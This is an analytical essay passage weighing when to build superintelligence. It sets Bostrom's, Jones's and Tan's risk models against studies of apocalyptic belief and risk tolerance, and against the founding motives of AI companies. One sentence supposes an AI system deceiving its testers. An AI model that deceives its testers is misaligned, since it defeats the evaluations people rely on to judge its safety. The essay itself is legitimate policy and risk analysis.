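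The value of the prize, U, is on both sides of this comparison, so increasing it does not make haste more attractive. A vast prize is a reason to make sure of getting it, even if that takes longer. Someone who expects a thousand years of bliss should therefore wait, as should someone who expects twenty extra years of retirement.

A larger U can change the decision in close cases, because it makes the ordinary years lived during the delay seem trivial by comparison. If the delay cut p only from 30% to 23%, someone who expected success to bring 1,000 years of life should still wait, but someone who expected 10,000 should not. Bostrom finds that this effect soon levels off. In his models, a future 10,000 times better than the present justifies hardly more haste than a moderately better one.

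Whether to delay AGI depends mainly on how fast safety improves compared with how fast people die. Roughly, another year's delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than the annual death rate multiplied by the chance of success. With a 1% death rate and a 30% chance of catastrophe, the reduction would have to exceed 0.7 percentage points.

Nobody knows how much a year of safety research would reduce the risk. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an AI company that first puts all its computing power into safety research and then follows its original development path up to a year late. In his scenario, this cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. But the 75% is a forecasting group's judgement, and the result depends on safety research being reasonably productive. If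 it is much less productive, the same protection would take years longer. A pause also does nothing about the danger from powerful models that are already running.

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) describes another drawback of delaying superintelligence. A superintelligence might protect humanity from other threats, such as engineered pandemics, so delay leaves people exposed to them for longer. He concludes that delay tends to reduce total risk only if the risk from AI is high compared with all the others.

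### How much is the prize worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk people should accept if the benefit is mostly money. In his first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of human extinction. As people get richer, they value their lives more and extra money less, so at some point they should stop using AI. Americans today value a year of life at about six times their annual consumption ($250,000 against $40,000). With these rates of growth and risk, they should stop when that ratio reaches ten.

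When society should stop using AI depends on how quickly extra money stops improving people's lives. Under log utility, each doubling of consumption makes people better off by the same amount, however rich they already are. Society should then use AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. Under stronger risk aversion, money can improve people's lives only up to a limit. Society should then stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%. If people are slightly more risk-averse than that, it should stop even earlier, with a total risk of 2%.

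The one-in-three figure also depends heavily on the assumed annual risk. If that risk is 2% rather than 1%, society should not use the AI at all, even under log utility.

Jones then supposes that AI brings infinite consumption immediately. Under log utility, infinite consumption is infinitely good, so any risk short of certain extinction is acceptable. Jones finds this "unappealing". If well-being has a ceiling, even infinite consumption justifies only about a 7% risk of extinction, or below 3% with the higher level of risk aversion.

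Longer lives raise the acceptable risk much more than greater wealth does. If AI also halves the death rate, so that people live for 200 years instead of 100, the acceptable risk rises to between 25% and 30%, even for risk-averse people. Jones's explanation is that extra life and extinction are "in the same units". In his model, a second century of life is as good as the first, apart from discounting, whereas additional wealth is worth less the more people already have. On this reasoning, the cures that Amodei and Nixon promise justify far more risk than the abundance does.

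Jones treats a 10% chance that everybody dies as equivalent to 10% of people certainly dying. He acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, and they should accept less risk than his figures imply. He also leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. Houlden (2024) added a pause to the model in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, and reported in August 2025 that, with corrected code, pausing was the best choice in some cases.

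### Bostrom's two answers

Bostrom's 2026 paper does include waiting. He assumes that people die at a rate of 2.5% a year, which corresponds to 40 remaining years, and that safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. These are some of the best delays for people alive today, from the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

| Share of risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 95% |
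|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

The longest delays come from a high initial risk and slow but real progress. If progress is fast, the work is soon done. If there is none, waiting achieves nothing, and launching at once is better than never launching, even at a 95% risk. The delays also end while the risk is still considerable. With a 50% initial risk and 10% progress, the best time to launch is when the remaining risk is about 19%.

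In his more detailed models, Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. He therefore favours moving quickly to AGI and then pausing for a few months or years before releasing it fully, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions".

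His death rate of 2.5% a year makes delay look more harmful in the short run than it is. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75% of the world's population a year, because people mostly die old and most people alive are not old yet. If ten years of safety work would halve a 30% risk, his formula gives a best delay of about two years at a death rate of 2.5%, but more than 13 years at 1%. The right rate is probably somewhere in between, because today's population will die faster as it ages.

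Bostrom also counts only people who are already alive. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he had counted everybody who might ever live, and concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than speed. A civilisation that spread through our supercluster of galaxies could support so many people that each second of delay loses the chance of more than ten trillion lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a decade wastes only a minute fraction of the total, whereas extinction wastes all of it. He calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

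In the earlier example, waiting ten years lost 10% of U because a tenth of the beneficiaries died. If future people count equally, waiting loses almost none of U, so it yields 0.85U instead of 0.77U. Acting now yields 0.70U.

The two papers are consistent. Bostrom had already written in 2003 that a utilitarian who cared only about existing people should emphasize speed more, because those people need the technology to arrive before they die. The 2026 paper works out that case with numbers. People's interests also differ within the present generation. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should take bigger gambles.

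Jones has a result that seems to go the other way. When he gives more weight to the future and assumes that AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90%. This is because the society in his model must choose between AI now and no AI ever, so refusing it denies longer lives to every later generation. If the society could wait, those generations could have both the longer lives and the lower risk, and concern for them would no longer favour taking such a large risk now.

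### Who gets to decide?

Bostrom's paper soon reached people who build AI. Anthropic's Clark (2026) summarised it in *Import AI 445* under the headline "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". In the line below, Clark noted that it might make sense to slow down at the very end, but the headline is much more definite than the paper.

The mathematician Olle Häggström worries about this kind of reader. In *Full speed ahead!*, he complains that Bostrom leaves out future generations and never mentions consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. The surgery analogy supports him, since patients normally decide for themselves whether to have an operation, while building superintelligence would be like operating on everybody, including healthy children.

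Kulveit, in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, objected that people also want things that a count of healthy years leaves out, such as the world not ending. Another reader pointed out that, by the same reasoning, any earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. A third noted that extinction is not the worst possible outcome, because a powerful few could use AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the view that only existing people's welfare counts, and that it may be one part of a more plausible view. His reply is a fair defence of the paper, but it does not justify a company acting on the paper's argument.

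### What millenarian belief adds

None of these models includes religious assumptions, but a believer could use unusual inputs. Five beliefs would change the results. In the table, q is the chance of extinction if a rival builds superintelligence, and L is the value of life after the rival succeeds.

| Belief | Change to the model | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The prize is boundless | U grows without limit | The break-even risk approaches 100% |
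| Success is certain | p falls to zero | Delay costs lives and buys nothing |
| Someone will build it anyway | (1 − q)L replaces S | Refusing to build no longer avoids the danger |
| Better us than them | p falls below q | Building looks like a safety measure |
| The present is worthless | S falls towards zero | The break-even risk approaches 100% |

Of Cohn's marks, total salvation comes closest to a **boundless prize**. If the choice is between now and never, an infinite U justifies any risk short of certain extinction, as Jones found with log utility. But if waiting would raise the chance of an infinite good from 70% to 77%, the expected value is infinite either way, so it gives no reason to wait. A sensible believer would presumably still wait for the better odds. Boundless hope is therefore most dangerous in people who think they have only one chance, perhaps because they expect to die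 before a safer version is ready.

**Certainty.** Someone who is sure of success can take an extreme risk without being risk-tolerant, because they see no danger. With p at zero, acting now yields U, and waiting ten years yields only 0.90U plus the value of the years in between. The young Yudkowsky, for example, trusted that superhuman minds would be ethical. Overconfidence has much the same effect. If the true risk is 30% but a developer believes it is 3%, they will see little gain in halving it, and will not think that gain worth ten years of deaths.

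If somebody else will build superintelligence anyway, refusing to build it yields (1 − q)L instead of S, where 1 − q is the chance of surviving the rival's system and L is the value of losing the race. If the rival's system would be exactly as dangerous as one's own, q equals p, and the chance of survival is the same either way. Building is then better whenever winning is better than losing, even if p is 90%.

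Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, proves that two rivals in a race will, under some conditions, deploy despite an expected loss. Tan calls these conditions the "suicide region" and finds that it gets wider as the possible catastrophe gets worse. This is because a catastrophe would hurt both rivals whichever one caused it, so its size doesn't affect either rival's decision about when to deploy.

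Tan's result assumes only that the race is already under way and that the winner takes almost everything, so it doesn't depend on faith in destiny. In an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which Tan cites, both sides can choose restraint before the race begins, and the prospect of a sufficiently terrible catastrophe does deter them. Tan also finds that making developers liable for harm, or making the winner share the prize, could close the suicide region. "Someone will build it" is therefore partly a claim about incentives that governments could change, though a person who regards it as fate would have no reason to try to change them.

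A company may accept an extreme risk because it believes it would build AGI more safely than its rivals. Suppose it thinks its own system has a 20% chance of causing extinction and a rival's has a 40% chance. If building first would stop the rival, the company should do it even if it gains nothing by winning, because humanity's chance of survival would be 80% instead of 60%. If both build and the risks are independent, that chance falls to 48% (0.80 × 0.60), which is worse than leaving the rival to build alone. The company therefore needs some reason to think it can make its rivals stop. It also needs an honest comparison of the two risks, which it is poorly placed to make because it is judging its own system.

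Haggstrom sees this attitude in the final paragraph of *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he thinks Amodei presents himself as "a kind of superhero leading humanity". The paragraph he quotes doesn't really support that reading, since Amodei credits humanity in general with the courage to prevail.

**Contempt for the present.** Someone who values ordinary life at a tenth of what most people do would cut S from 40 to 4. Even if success brought only 60 years, the break-even risk would rise from 33% to 93%. The ordinary years gained by waiting would also count for very little. Wessinger's catastrophic millennialists see the world in roughly this way.

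S can also be low because of a person's actual circumstances. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable have less to lose and should generally prefer an earlier launch, and Jones reaches a similar conclusion about people with low incomes. By the same reasoning, the heads of AI companies should be among the most cautious people, because they are rich and mostly in good health. If they are not cautious, they are either thinking of other people's suffering or acting on one of the other beliefs.

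(Successionists change yet another term, by giving human extinction a value above zero.)

### How belief can increase caution

Avertive believers, who hope to prevent a catastrophe, would use the same model to argue for caution. If p is close to one, (1 − p)U is small and never building looks better. But a high p alone doesn't justify waiting. In Bostrom's table, an immediate launch is still best at a 95% risk if there is no hope of reducing it, because a 5% chance of 1,400 years is worth more than 40 years. If the same risk shrinks by a tenth each year, it is best to wait more than 15 years. Because avertive believers think the danger can be reduced, they have a reason to wait that Wojcik's fatalists, who think doom is fixed, may lack.

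Caution about extinction can also lead to extreme conclusions. If extinction would destroy a future of value V, then reducing the probability of extinction by d justifies any loss up to d × V. When V is astronomical, even a tiny d can justify a huge loss. Haggstrom cites Bostrom's claim, in a 2013 paper, that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. Read literally, this could excuse killing many people for a very small gain in safety. Haggstrom wrote in 2016 that he felt "extremely uneasy" about politicians treating the claim as a guide to policy.

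This argument also depends on a boundless prize, which the believer now fears losing. It also has a practical weakness, since it works only if the drastic action lowers the risk. Bostrom lists ways a campaign for a pause could go wrong, including activists turning to violence, which could make careful policy impossible, and an enforcement system that pushes the world towards totalitarianism. Somebody who can't tell whether an action would raise or lower the risk by a millionth of a percentage point can't justify it by multiplying that number by V.

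The belief that an AGI catastrophe can be averted can even lead a founder to build AGI, if they think that rivals will not stop and trust only their own company to be careful.

### Are any of these arguments religious?

People can hold every one of these views without any religious feeling. Bostrom explicitly excludes theology from his analysis, along with aliens and the possibility that we live in a simulation. Jones uses the standard tools of economics, and Tan uses those of finance. An atheist with a heart condition could weigh the probabilities and want superintelligence soon. So hearing such arguments inside an AI company is not evidence that anyone there is religious.

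However, nobody has measured p, U or how quickly safety research reduces danger, so anyone who uses the formulas has to estimate them, and hope can influence the estimates. An estimate that never changes, whatever the evidence, would be one sign of this. A developer who thinks the risk is low because AI systems have behaved well should raise the estimate when one deceives its testers, and a developer who thinks rivals will never stop should reconsider if they offer to. Someone who regards success or inevitability as part of the meaning of history will probably find a reason not to revise their view in either case.

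It would also be suspicious if all of a person's estimates favoured building AGI. The size of the potential benefits has no obvious connection with how safe the technology is, whether rivals would agree to stop, or which company is the most careful. Someone who believes that the benefits are boundless, the danger is small, the race can't be stopped and their own company is the best one to win it may have reasoned backwards from a wish to build AGI.

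But money could bias the estimates in the same direction, and so could ambition, which Haggstrom thinks motivates Amodei more than profit does. Separating these influences would require comparing believers and non-believers who have similar incentives.

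## What do studies show about apocalyptic belief and tolerance of risk?

Nobody seems to have compared believers and non-believers inside AI companies. But researchers have asked members of the public whether they expect the world to end, and have studied whether people who expect this accept more danger than people who don't.

The most relevant work is *End of world beliefs are common, diverse* (2026), by Billet, White and two other psychologists. They developed a questionnaire in six pilot studies with 2,079 people, then gave it to 1,409 American adults in mid-2025, recruiting Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelicals, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. They registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before the main survey, which made it harder to pick a favorable analysis afterwards.

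*Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End* (Felton, 2026) reports that 28.9% of respondents agreed that the world would end in their lifetime. Matthew Billet, the lead researcher, explained in DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that some people mean human extinction, some the collapse of civilisation, and some a transformation that may lead to utopia. The third group's view is close to that of the millenarians.

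### Five beliefs about the end

The questionnaire measured five beliefs about the end of the world: how soon it will come, whether humans will cause it, whether God will, how much control one personally has over it, and whether it will be good or bad. Each participant then read about one randomly assigned category of global risk (economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological). They said how severe they thought the threat was, how much of its harm they would tolerate, and whether they supported extreme action against it. These actions were spending 10% of America's GDP on the problem, imposing martial law, and overthrowing the government and social order.

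| Belief | People who held it more strongly |
|---|---|
| The end is near | Saw threats as more severe and supported more extreme action |
| Humans will cause it | Saw threats as more severe |
| God or another supernatural force will cause it | Supported less extreme action |
| I have some control over it | Were more willing to accept drastic government measures |
| It will turn out to be good | Tolerated more risk and supported more extreme action |

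StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026) reports that end-of-world beliefs accounted for about 15% of the variation in how severe people thought the threats were, and about 16% of the variation in how much risk they would tolerate. A correlation of about 0.4 would explain the same amount, which is a lot for a survey of attitudes but leaves most of the variation unexplained. StudyFinds sets these figures beside political conservatism, which explained less than 6%. That comparison means very little, because the 6% is a share of the variation in end-of-world beliefs, not in responses to risk.

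Petrova (2026) reports in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* that the links between apocalyptic beliefs and responses to risk remained after the researchers controlled for neuroticism, conservatism, conspiratorial thinking and religious fundamentalism. The researchers randomly assigned the threat each person read about, but not people's views on the apocalypse, so an underlying trait could produce both the views and the responses to risk.

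The study also provides little evidence about AI in particular. With five risk categories, only about 280 people would have answered about technological risks, which included disinformation as well as AI. The main results combine all five categories.

### Expecting a good ending

People who expect a good ending were more supportive of drastic measures than others were. This puzzled the researchers, because people who welcome the end might be expected to simply let it happen. The result is the closest thing in this literature to a direct answer about AI leaders, and it supports the worry about them.

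The choice of extreme actions may explain part of this. Someone who hopes that a better world will follow the collapse of this one could favor overthrowing the government for its own sake. Support for spending 10% of GDP is a much clearer test of whether people want to prevent something. Some people may also pick high numbers on every scale, which would make hope, tolerance and support for action rise together. That can't fully explain the pattern, though, because belief in a divine cause was associated with less support for action.

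Billet suggests that people can tolerate distressing threats if they think they have a personal role in the apocalypse and that utopia will follow. This description fits some AI leaders well. A founder may think that AGI is near, that humans will bring about the transformation, that the right company can steer it, and that a golden age will follow. That founder would hold four of the five beliefs in the table, all but the belief in a divine cause, which made people more passive. If the pattern carried over, the founder would consider the danger severe and tolerate it anyway. Sutskever's colleagues described something like this when they said he had become both more excited and more afraid.

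However, the survey measured a different kind of tolerance from the one that matters here. Respondents said how much harm they could tolerate from a threat, such as a debt crisis, with nothing offered in return. An AI executive accepts a danger in exchange for a possible reward, and helps to create that danger.

The survey also included few people like the founder. Non-religious participants were about as likely as everyone else to think that humans could cause the end, but they did not see the end as good. Evangelicals and Muslims were the most positive about it and also scored highest on belief in a divine cause. So the link between hope and tolerance of risk probably comes mostly from people who expect God to bring about a good end.

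### A better future makes extinction worse

An older set of experiments suggests that hope could make people more careful. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everybody. Most people rank them in that order, from best to worst. The philosopher Derek Parfit asked whether the bigger difference is between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. People who choose the difference between the second and third think extinction is uniquely bad, because humanity could recover from losing 80% of its members but not from losing all of them.

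The researchers gave some participants only the three outcomes. They reminded others that survivors could have a long future, and told a third group that this future would be better than today "in every conceivable way", without war, crime or depression. These are the shares who judged extinction uniquely bad, among people who had ranked the three outcomes in the expected order:

| Sample | Outcomes only | Reminder of the long term | Wonderful future |
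|---|---|---|---|
| British public | 23% | 50% | 77% |
| American public | 19% | 39% | 67% |
| Oxford students | 37% | Not tested | 77% |
| People devoted to reducing existential risk | 86% | Not tested | 95% |

In the two public samples, reminding people that there would be a future produced roughly half of the total increase, and describing that future as wonderful produced the rest. In another American sample, people who expected a better future tended to think extinction would be worse, with a correlation of 0.51.

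Utopian hopes could still make people reckless despite these results, because in the experiments the wonderful future was coming anyway unless a catastrophe prevented it. People had more to lose, and so more reason to be careful, and they didn't have to risk extinction to get that future. In the break-even formula for building superintelligence, such a future raises the value of not building it as well as the value of success. For an AI leader who thinks superintelligence is the only route to utopia, the hope of utopia raises only the value of success, which makes a gamble look better.

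Researchers could easily test this difference by telling half the participants that the wonderful future will arrive by itself and the other half that only a dangerous technology can deliver it, then asking both groups what chance of extinction they would accept. Schubert and colleagues asked only how bad the outcomes were.

The study's existential-risk sample looks more like the staff of an AI company than the other samples do, with an average age of about 30 and only 14% women. The study recruited this sample through an effective altruism newsletter and social media groups, but kept only people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause, so the sample can't show what less worried people in the same circles think.

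### Stated probabilities and real priorities

People who give a high probability of doom do not necessarily want much done about it. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, surveyed people in the United States and China between 2022 and 2024. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and the median Chinese participant at 15%. Asked in isolation, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. But when another American sample ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth on average, below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness and law and order. (It did beat transport and car crashes.)

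The researchers also asked how likely extinction would have to be before it deserved to come first. The median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in China. They then tried to change people's minds in two experiments:

- They first asked some participants about a risk that could kill everyone in a city of one million, to make the scale of extinction more vivid. This cut the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but those participants gave extinction no more priority over issues such as healthcare.
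- They taught others to multiply the probability of an outcome by its value, in a lesson of 10 to 15 minutes. Neither their thresholds nor their priorities changed. The lesson did lower their median estimate of the chance of extinction, from 12% to 5%, which was not the idea.

The probabilities people state seem only loosely connected to what they want done. The Mayan calendar poll that Levy cites is a cruder example. If AI executives are at all similar, one who gives a 20% chance of doom and keeps building may never have weighed that risk against the decision to continue.

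Coleman and colleagues also provide a baseline for successionism. Between 6.5% and 9% of their participants said that human extinction within the next hundred years would be good, and another fifth to a quarter said it would be neither good nor bad. Critch recalled a figure of about 5% for AI professionals. The questions differ, but these figures do not suggest that AI professionals are unusually keen on extinction.

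Public opinion may have changed since these surveys. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports a September Politico poll in which most Americans accepted that AI could destroy humanity.

### End-times belief and climate policy

People who expect the world to end soon may see little point in protecting its future. Barker and Bearce (2013) tested this idea in *End-Times Theology, the Shadow of the Future, and Public Resistance* and found that Americans who believed in Christian end-times theology were less likely than others to support policies against global warming. They attributed this to time horizons, meaning how far ahead people look when they think about the good of society.

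Their measure of end-times belief is weak. Dolan (2013), in *Belief In Biblical End-Times Stifling US Climate Change Action*, quotes their figure that 76% of Republicans in a 2006 sample said they believed in the Second Coming. That is ordinary Christian doctrine, and many people who hold it have no idea when Christ will return. Because most Republicans share the belief, its effect is also hard to separate from the effect of being a Republican.

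*Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity*, a cross-national study of religion and climate attitudes, describes the evidence from other researchers as mixed. It cites research on young evangelicals for whom the apocalypse could mean renewal rather than outright destruction. Religion Dispatches' *Does End Time Belief Really Cause Climate Change Apathy?* lists Al Gore, E. O. Wilson and Bill Moyers among those who think believers have little incentive to protect the environment.

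The 2026 survey contradicts the explanation based on time horizons. People who thought the end was near supported more extreme action. "They care deeply," Billet said of them in UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?* People who thought God was in charge were the ones who resisted it. Barker and Bearce may therefore have found a real effect but explained it wrongly, since their believers expected both an end and a God who would bring it about.

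AI leaders who expect a transformation soon usually don't think God will cause it, so neither study gives much reason to expect apathy from them. The nearest secular equivalent is the belief that superintelligence is inevitable, as in Sutton's account of the universe moving towards designed minds. Leaving matters to the universe could plausibly discourage prevention in much the same way as leaving them to God, but the survey didn't cover that.

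### God as a safety net

Belief might also make people take more risks by making danger seem smaller. *Anticipating divine protection?* (Kupor, Laurin and Levav, 2015) reported seven studies in which reminders of God made people more willing to take risks unrelated to morality. The reminders did this by making the risky option seem less dangerous, and their effect was stronger on people who saw God as a reliable protector. On this account, believers are no more tolerant of danger than other people, but they perceive less of it.

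Gervais, McKee and Malik (2020), in *Do Religious Primes Increase Risk Taking?*, repeated two of the original studies with 1,104 people and found that reminders of God had no effect on risk taking. The combined original and new data were about 11 times more likely if the reminders made no difference than if they did. FORRT's *Anticipating Divine Protection?*, an entry in a database of replications, records two failed attempts to repeat the work.

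Cindel White, Chloe Dean and Kristin Laurin thought the earlier experiments had failed because subtle religious reminders don't work, so they had American Christians think explicitly about God's influence on their lives. These participants were more willing than a control group to take recreational, social and career risks, according to Neuroscience News' *Leap of Faith*. The difference was 0.28 standard deviations, which means that if you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had thought about God would be more willing about 58% of the time. The study had 631 participants, according to Nautilus' *Thinking About God May Encourage Risk-Taking*.

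This is decent evidence of a small effect in Christians who believe that God protects them. White and colleagues preregistered the study, which was fairly large, but Laurin had also worked on the original paper, and nobody outside the group seems to have repeated the new version. White pointed out that the study doesn't show whether religious people take more risks than non-religious people. Thinking about moving to another city for a job is also very different from endangering other people.

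An AI developer who doesn't believe in a god would need to trust some other protector to feel safe taking risks. The young Yudkowsky trusted the ethical superintelligences he called Powers, and Sutskever may have trusted a superintelligence that would love us. In both cases the protector was also the source of the danger, so misplaced trust would do far more harm than it does when a mountaineer prays for safety.

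Belief in personal survival could have a similar effect. In *It's the End of the World and I Feel Fine*, Lifshin, Greenberg and colleagues had people read an article predicting the end of humanity. In two studies, people who firmly believed in an immortal soul resisted the prediction less than people who did not. In three others, soul believers resisted scientific evidence for the prediction more after thinking about symbolic immortality, such as living on through one's work or descendants. These studies are weak evidence about developers who hope to upload their minds, because the results are mixed and accepting a forecast of extinction is different from accepting extinction itself.

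### Religious counties and cautious firms

Most of the research above relies on surveys, but Gilles Hilary and Kai Wai Hui studied company behaviour in *Does Religion Matter in Corporate Decision Making in America?* (2009). They compared American firms by the share of religious adherents in the county where each had its headquarters. Firms in more religious counties had less variable share returns and profits. They also invested less and grew more slowly, but the stock market reacted more favourably when they announced an investment, which suggests that they chose investments more carefully.

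Even if building AGI were a religion, this study wouldn't be a good reason to expect its followers to be cautious. Hilary and Hui measured membership of ordinary congregations, most of which don't teach that their members' work is about to transform the world. They measured it among people living in a firm's county rather than among its executives, and a firm in a religious county can be run by an atheist. Religious counties also differ from other counties in many ways that a study can only partly adjust for.

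The study is, however, evidence against the idea that religious feeling in general causes recklessness. Churchgoing is associated with caution in these firms, while belief in a protective God seems to make some people slightly bolder, so the content of a belief probably matters more than whether it counts as religion.

### When prophecies fail

The best-known work on apocalyptic belief concerns what happens when the predicted end doesn't come. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, who lived near Chicago, predicted that a flood would destroy much of the world on 21 December and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter sent observers to join the group under false pretences. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), they reported that when no flood came, the most committed members believed more strongly and began seeking converts, which they had hardly done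 before. They explained this by cognitive dissonance, arguing that people who have given up jobs and possessions for a belief find it painful to admit that it was wrong, and that winning converts makes it feel right again.

Thomas Kelly's *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025) uses newly available archives to argue that this account is false and that Festinger and his colleagues knew it. According to Kelly, the group was already seeking converts before the date, and afterwards Martin recanted, the recruiting stopped and the group soon fell apart. The observers also influenced the group. They invented psychic messages, and Riecken posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted to triggering the climax of the story. If Kelly is right, Martin's group isn't evidence that failed prophecies strengthen belief.

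The argument now depends on other cases, which show a weaker pattern. Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden (1962) studied a Pentecostal group of about a hundred people who spent 42 days in fallout shelters waiting for a nuclear war. They came out with their faith intact but did not try to convert anyone. Lorne Dawson (1999) reviewed the case studies then available and concluded that groups often survive a failed prophecy, usually by reinterpreting it, and that trying harder to win converts is only one possible response. These studies may overstate how often groups survive, because researchers rarely study groups that dissolve quickly.

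Martin's later life also complicates Kelly's account a little. For decades, under the name Sister Thedra, she continued to say she received messages from higher beings, so a person can give up a predicted date and still keep the worldview that produced it.

Cognitive dissonance theory does not depend on the study of one flying-saucer group, since most of the evidence for it comes from laboratories. The laboratory evidence has also been challenged. In 2024 David Vaidis and colleagues reported that 39 laboratories had repeated a classic type of experiment, in which people write an essay against their own opinion. The writers' opinions did shift towards what they had written. The theory predicts a larger shift among people who felt free to refuse, but the laboratories did not find one.

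So it is still reasonable to say that belief can survive a failed prediction, particularly if believers can reinterpret what they predicted. But we can no longer assume that an AI company will become more fanatical if its forecast fails. Some of its staff might, while others would push the date back or leave.

### From the public to AI executives

The people in these studies had no power over the outcome. A respondent who says that martial law would be a good response to a pandemic will not have to impose it, so the answer has no consequences for the respondent. An AI executive's answer can affect everyone, and changing it could cost the executive a fortune. Either difference could influence tolerance of risk more than belief in the apocalypse does.

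It isn't clear whether power makes people more or less cautious. Responsibility makes some people more careful, but Cameron Anderson and Adam Galinsky (2006) reported that people who felt powerful were more optimistic about risks and more willing to take them. Their experiments come from a period when psychologists relied heavily on subtle prompts, and quite a few results of that kind have failed to replicate, including those of the first studies on reminders of God.

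Averages are also a poor guide to the heads of AI companies, who are few and highly selected. The 2026 survey found tendencies among people with a mean age of 50 who either belonged to an Abrahamic religion or had no religion. UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* acknowledges that the researchers had not tested whether the beliefs predicted responses to risk in Canada, the other country where they had tested the questionnaire. Someone who founds a company expecting to change history was probably already more comfortable with risk than most people, and that could explain both the hopes and the risk-taking.

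A useful study of AI staff would have to measure separately how much danger they see and how much they accept. Researchers could measure the five beliefs, then ask everyone whether they would launch the same hypothetical system, given a stated chance of extinction and stated benefits if it worked. If those who expect a golden age were more willing to launch, even when compared with people who have similar jobs and shareholdings, that would be evidence of greater tolerance for risk. If they were more willing only when they could use their own estimate of the danger, the belief would be making them more optimistic about the odds, and better evidence about the danger might change their minds.

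## Have these beliefs changed decisions at AI companies?

Belief in AGI seems to have mattered most when people were deciding whether to found AI companies. It explains less of what the companies have done since, because the founders then also had money, rivals and reputations to think about.

### Four explanations

There are at least four reasons why AI leaders might keep building something they call possibly lethal. They may expect it to transform the world for good, as millenarians do. They may want money and status. They may fear losing to a rival company or to China. Or they may have judged soberly that it is safer to take part than to leave AI to less careful people. Most of the time all four motives recommend building quickly, so everyday behaviour is poor evidence for any of them. They make different predictions about rarer situations:

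| Explanation | What it predicts that the others do not |
|---|---|
| Millenarian belief | Leaders would keep going even if every rival verifiably stopped, because delay postpones salvation |
| Money and status | Leaders would drop AGI if something else paid better |
| Competition | Leaders would speed up and slow down with their rivals, and would accept a limit that bound everyone |
| Taking part is safer | Leaders would help a more careful rival to win, and would quit if their own company was making things worse |

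A leader can have all four motives. It is also hard to tell a sober participant from an avertive believer, who thinks that the right company can prevent the catastrophe. The best clue is whether the leader's view of the company changes with the evidence.

### Before there was any money in it

The case for belief is strongest in the early years. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010, when most AI researchers found talk of AGI embarrassing and nobody was making money from it. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funded at that time, and had been "critical in the decision to start openai". (Yudkowsky, who thinks such companies are on course to kill everyone, was presumably not flattered.)

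OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit, so it had no shares to offer. Sutskever later said he had turned down offers of several times what it paid him, which suggests that money was not his only motive.

The belief that affected decisions seems to have been that someone would build AI anyway, rather than a hope of salvation. In May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email became public only through Musk's lawsuit, so Altman was not writing for a large audience. But Musk was rich and afraid of Google, so Altman may have chosen an argument that would appeal to him.

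Several AI companies were founded by people who did not trust the existing ones with AGI. Musk helped found OpenAI because he distrusted Google. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic. Musk set up xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Each new company added a competitor, so founders who feared a race helped create the one that AI leaders now describe as an outside force.

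Money became a motive fairly soon. In private notes from 2017, which the same lawsuit made public, Brockman asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" OpenAI had hardly anything to sell at the time. Brockman may also have believed in the mission.

### The removal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors (Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo) dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. OpenAI reinstated him five days later.

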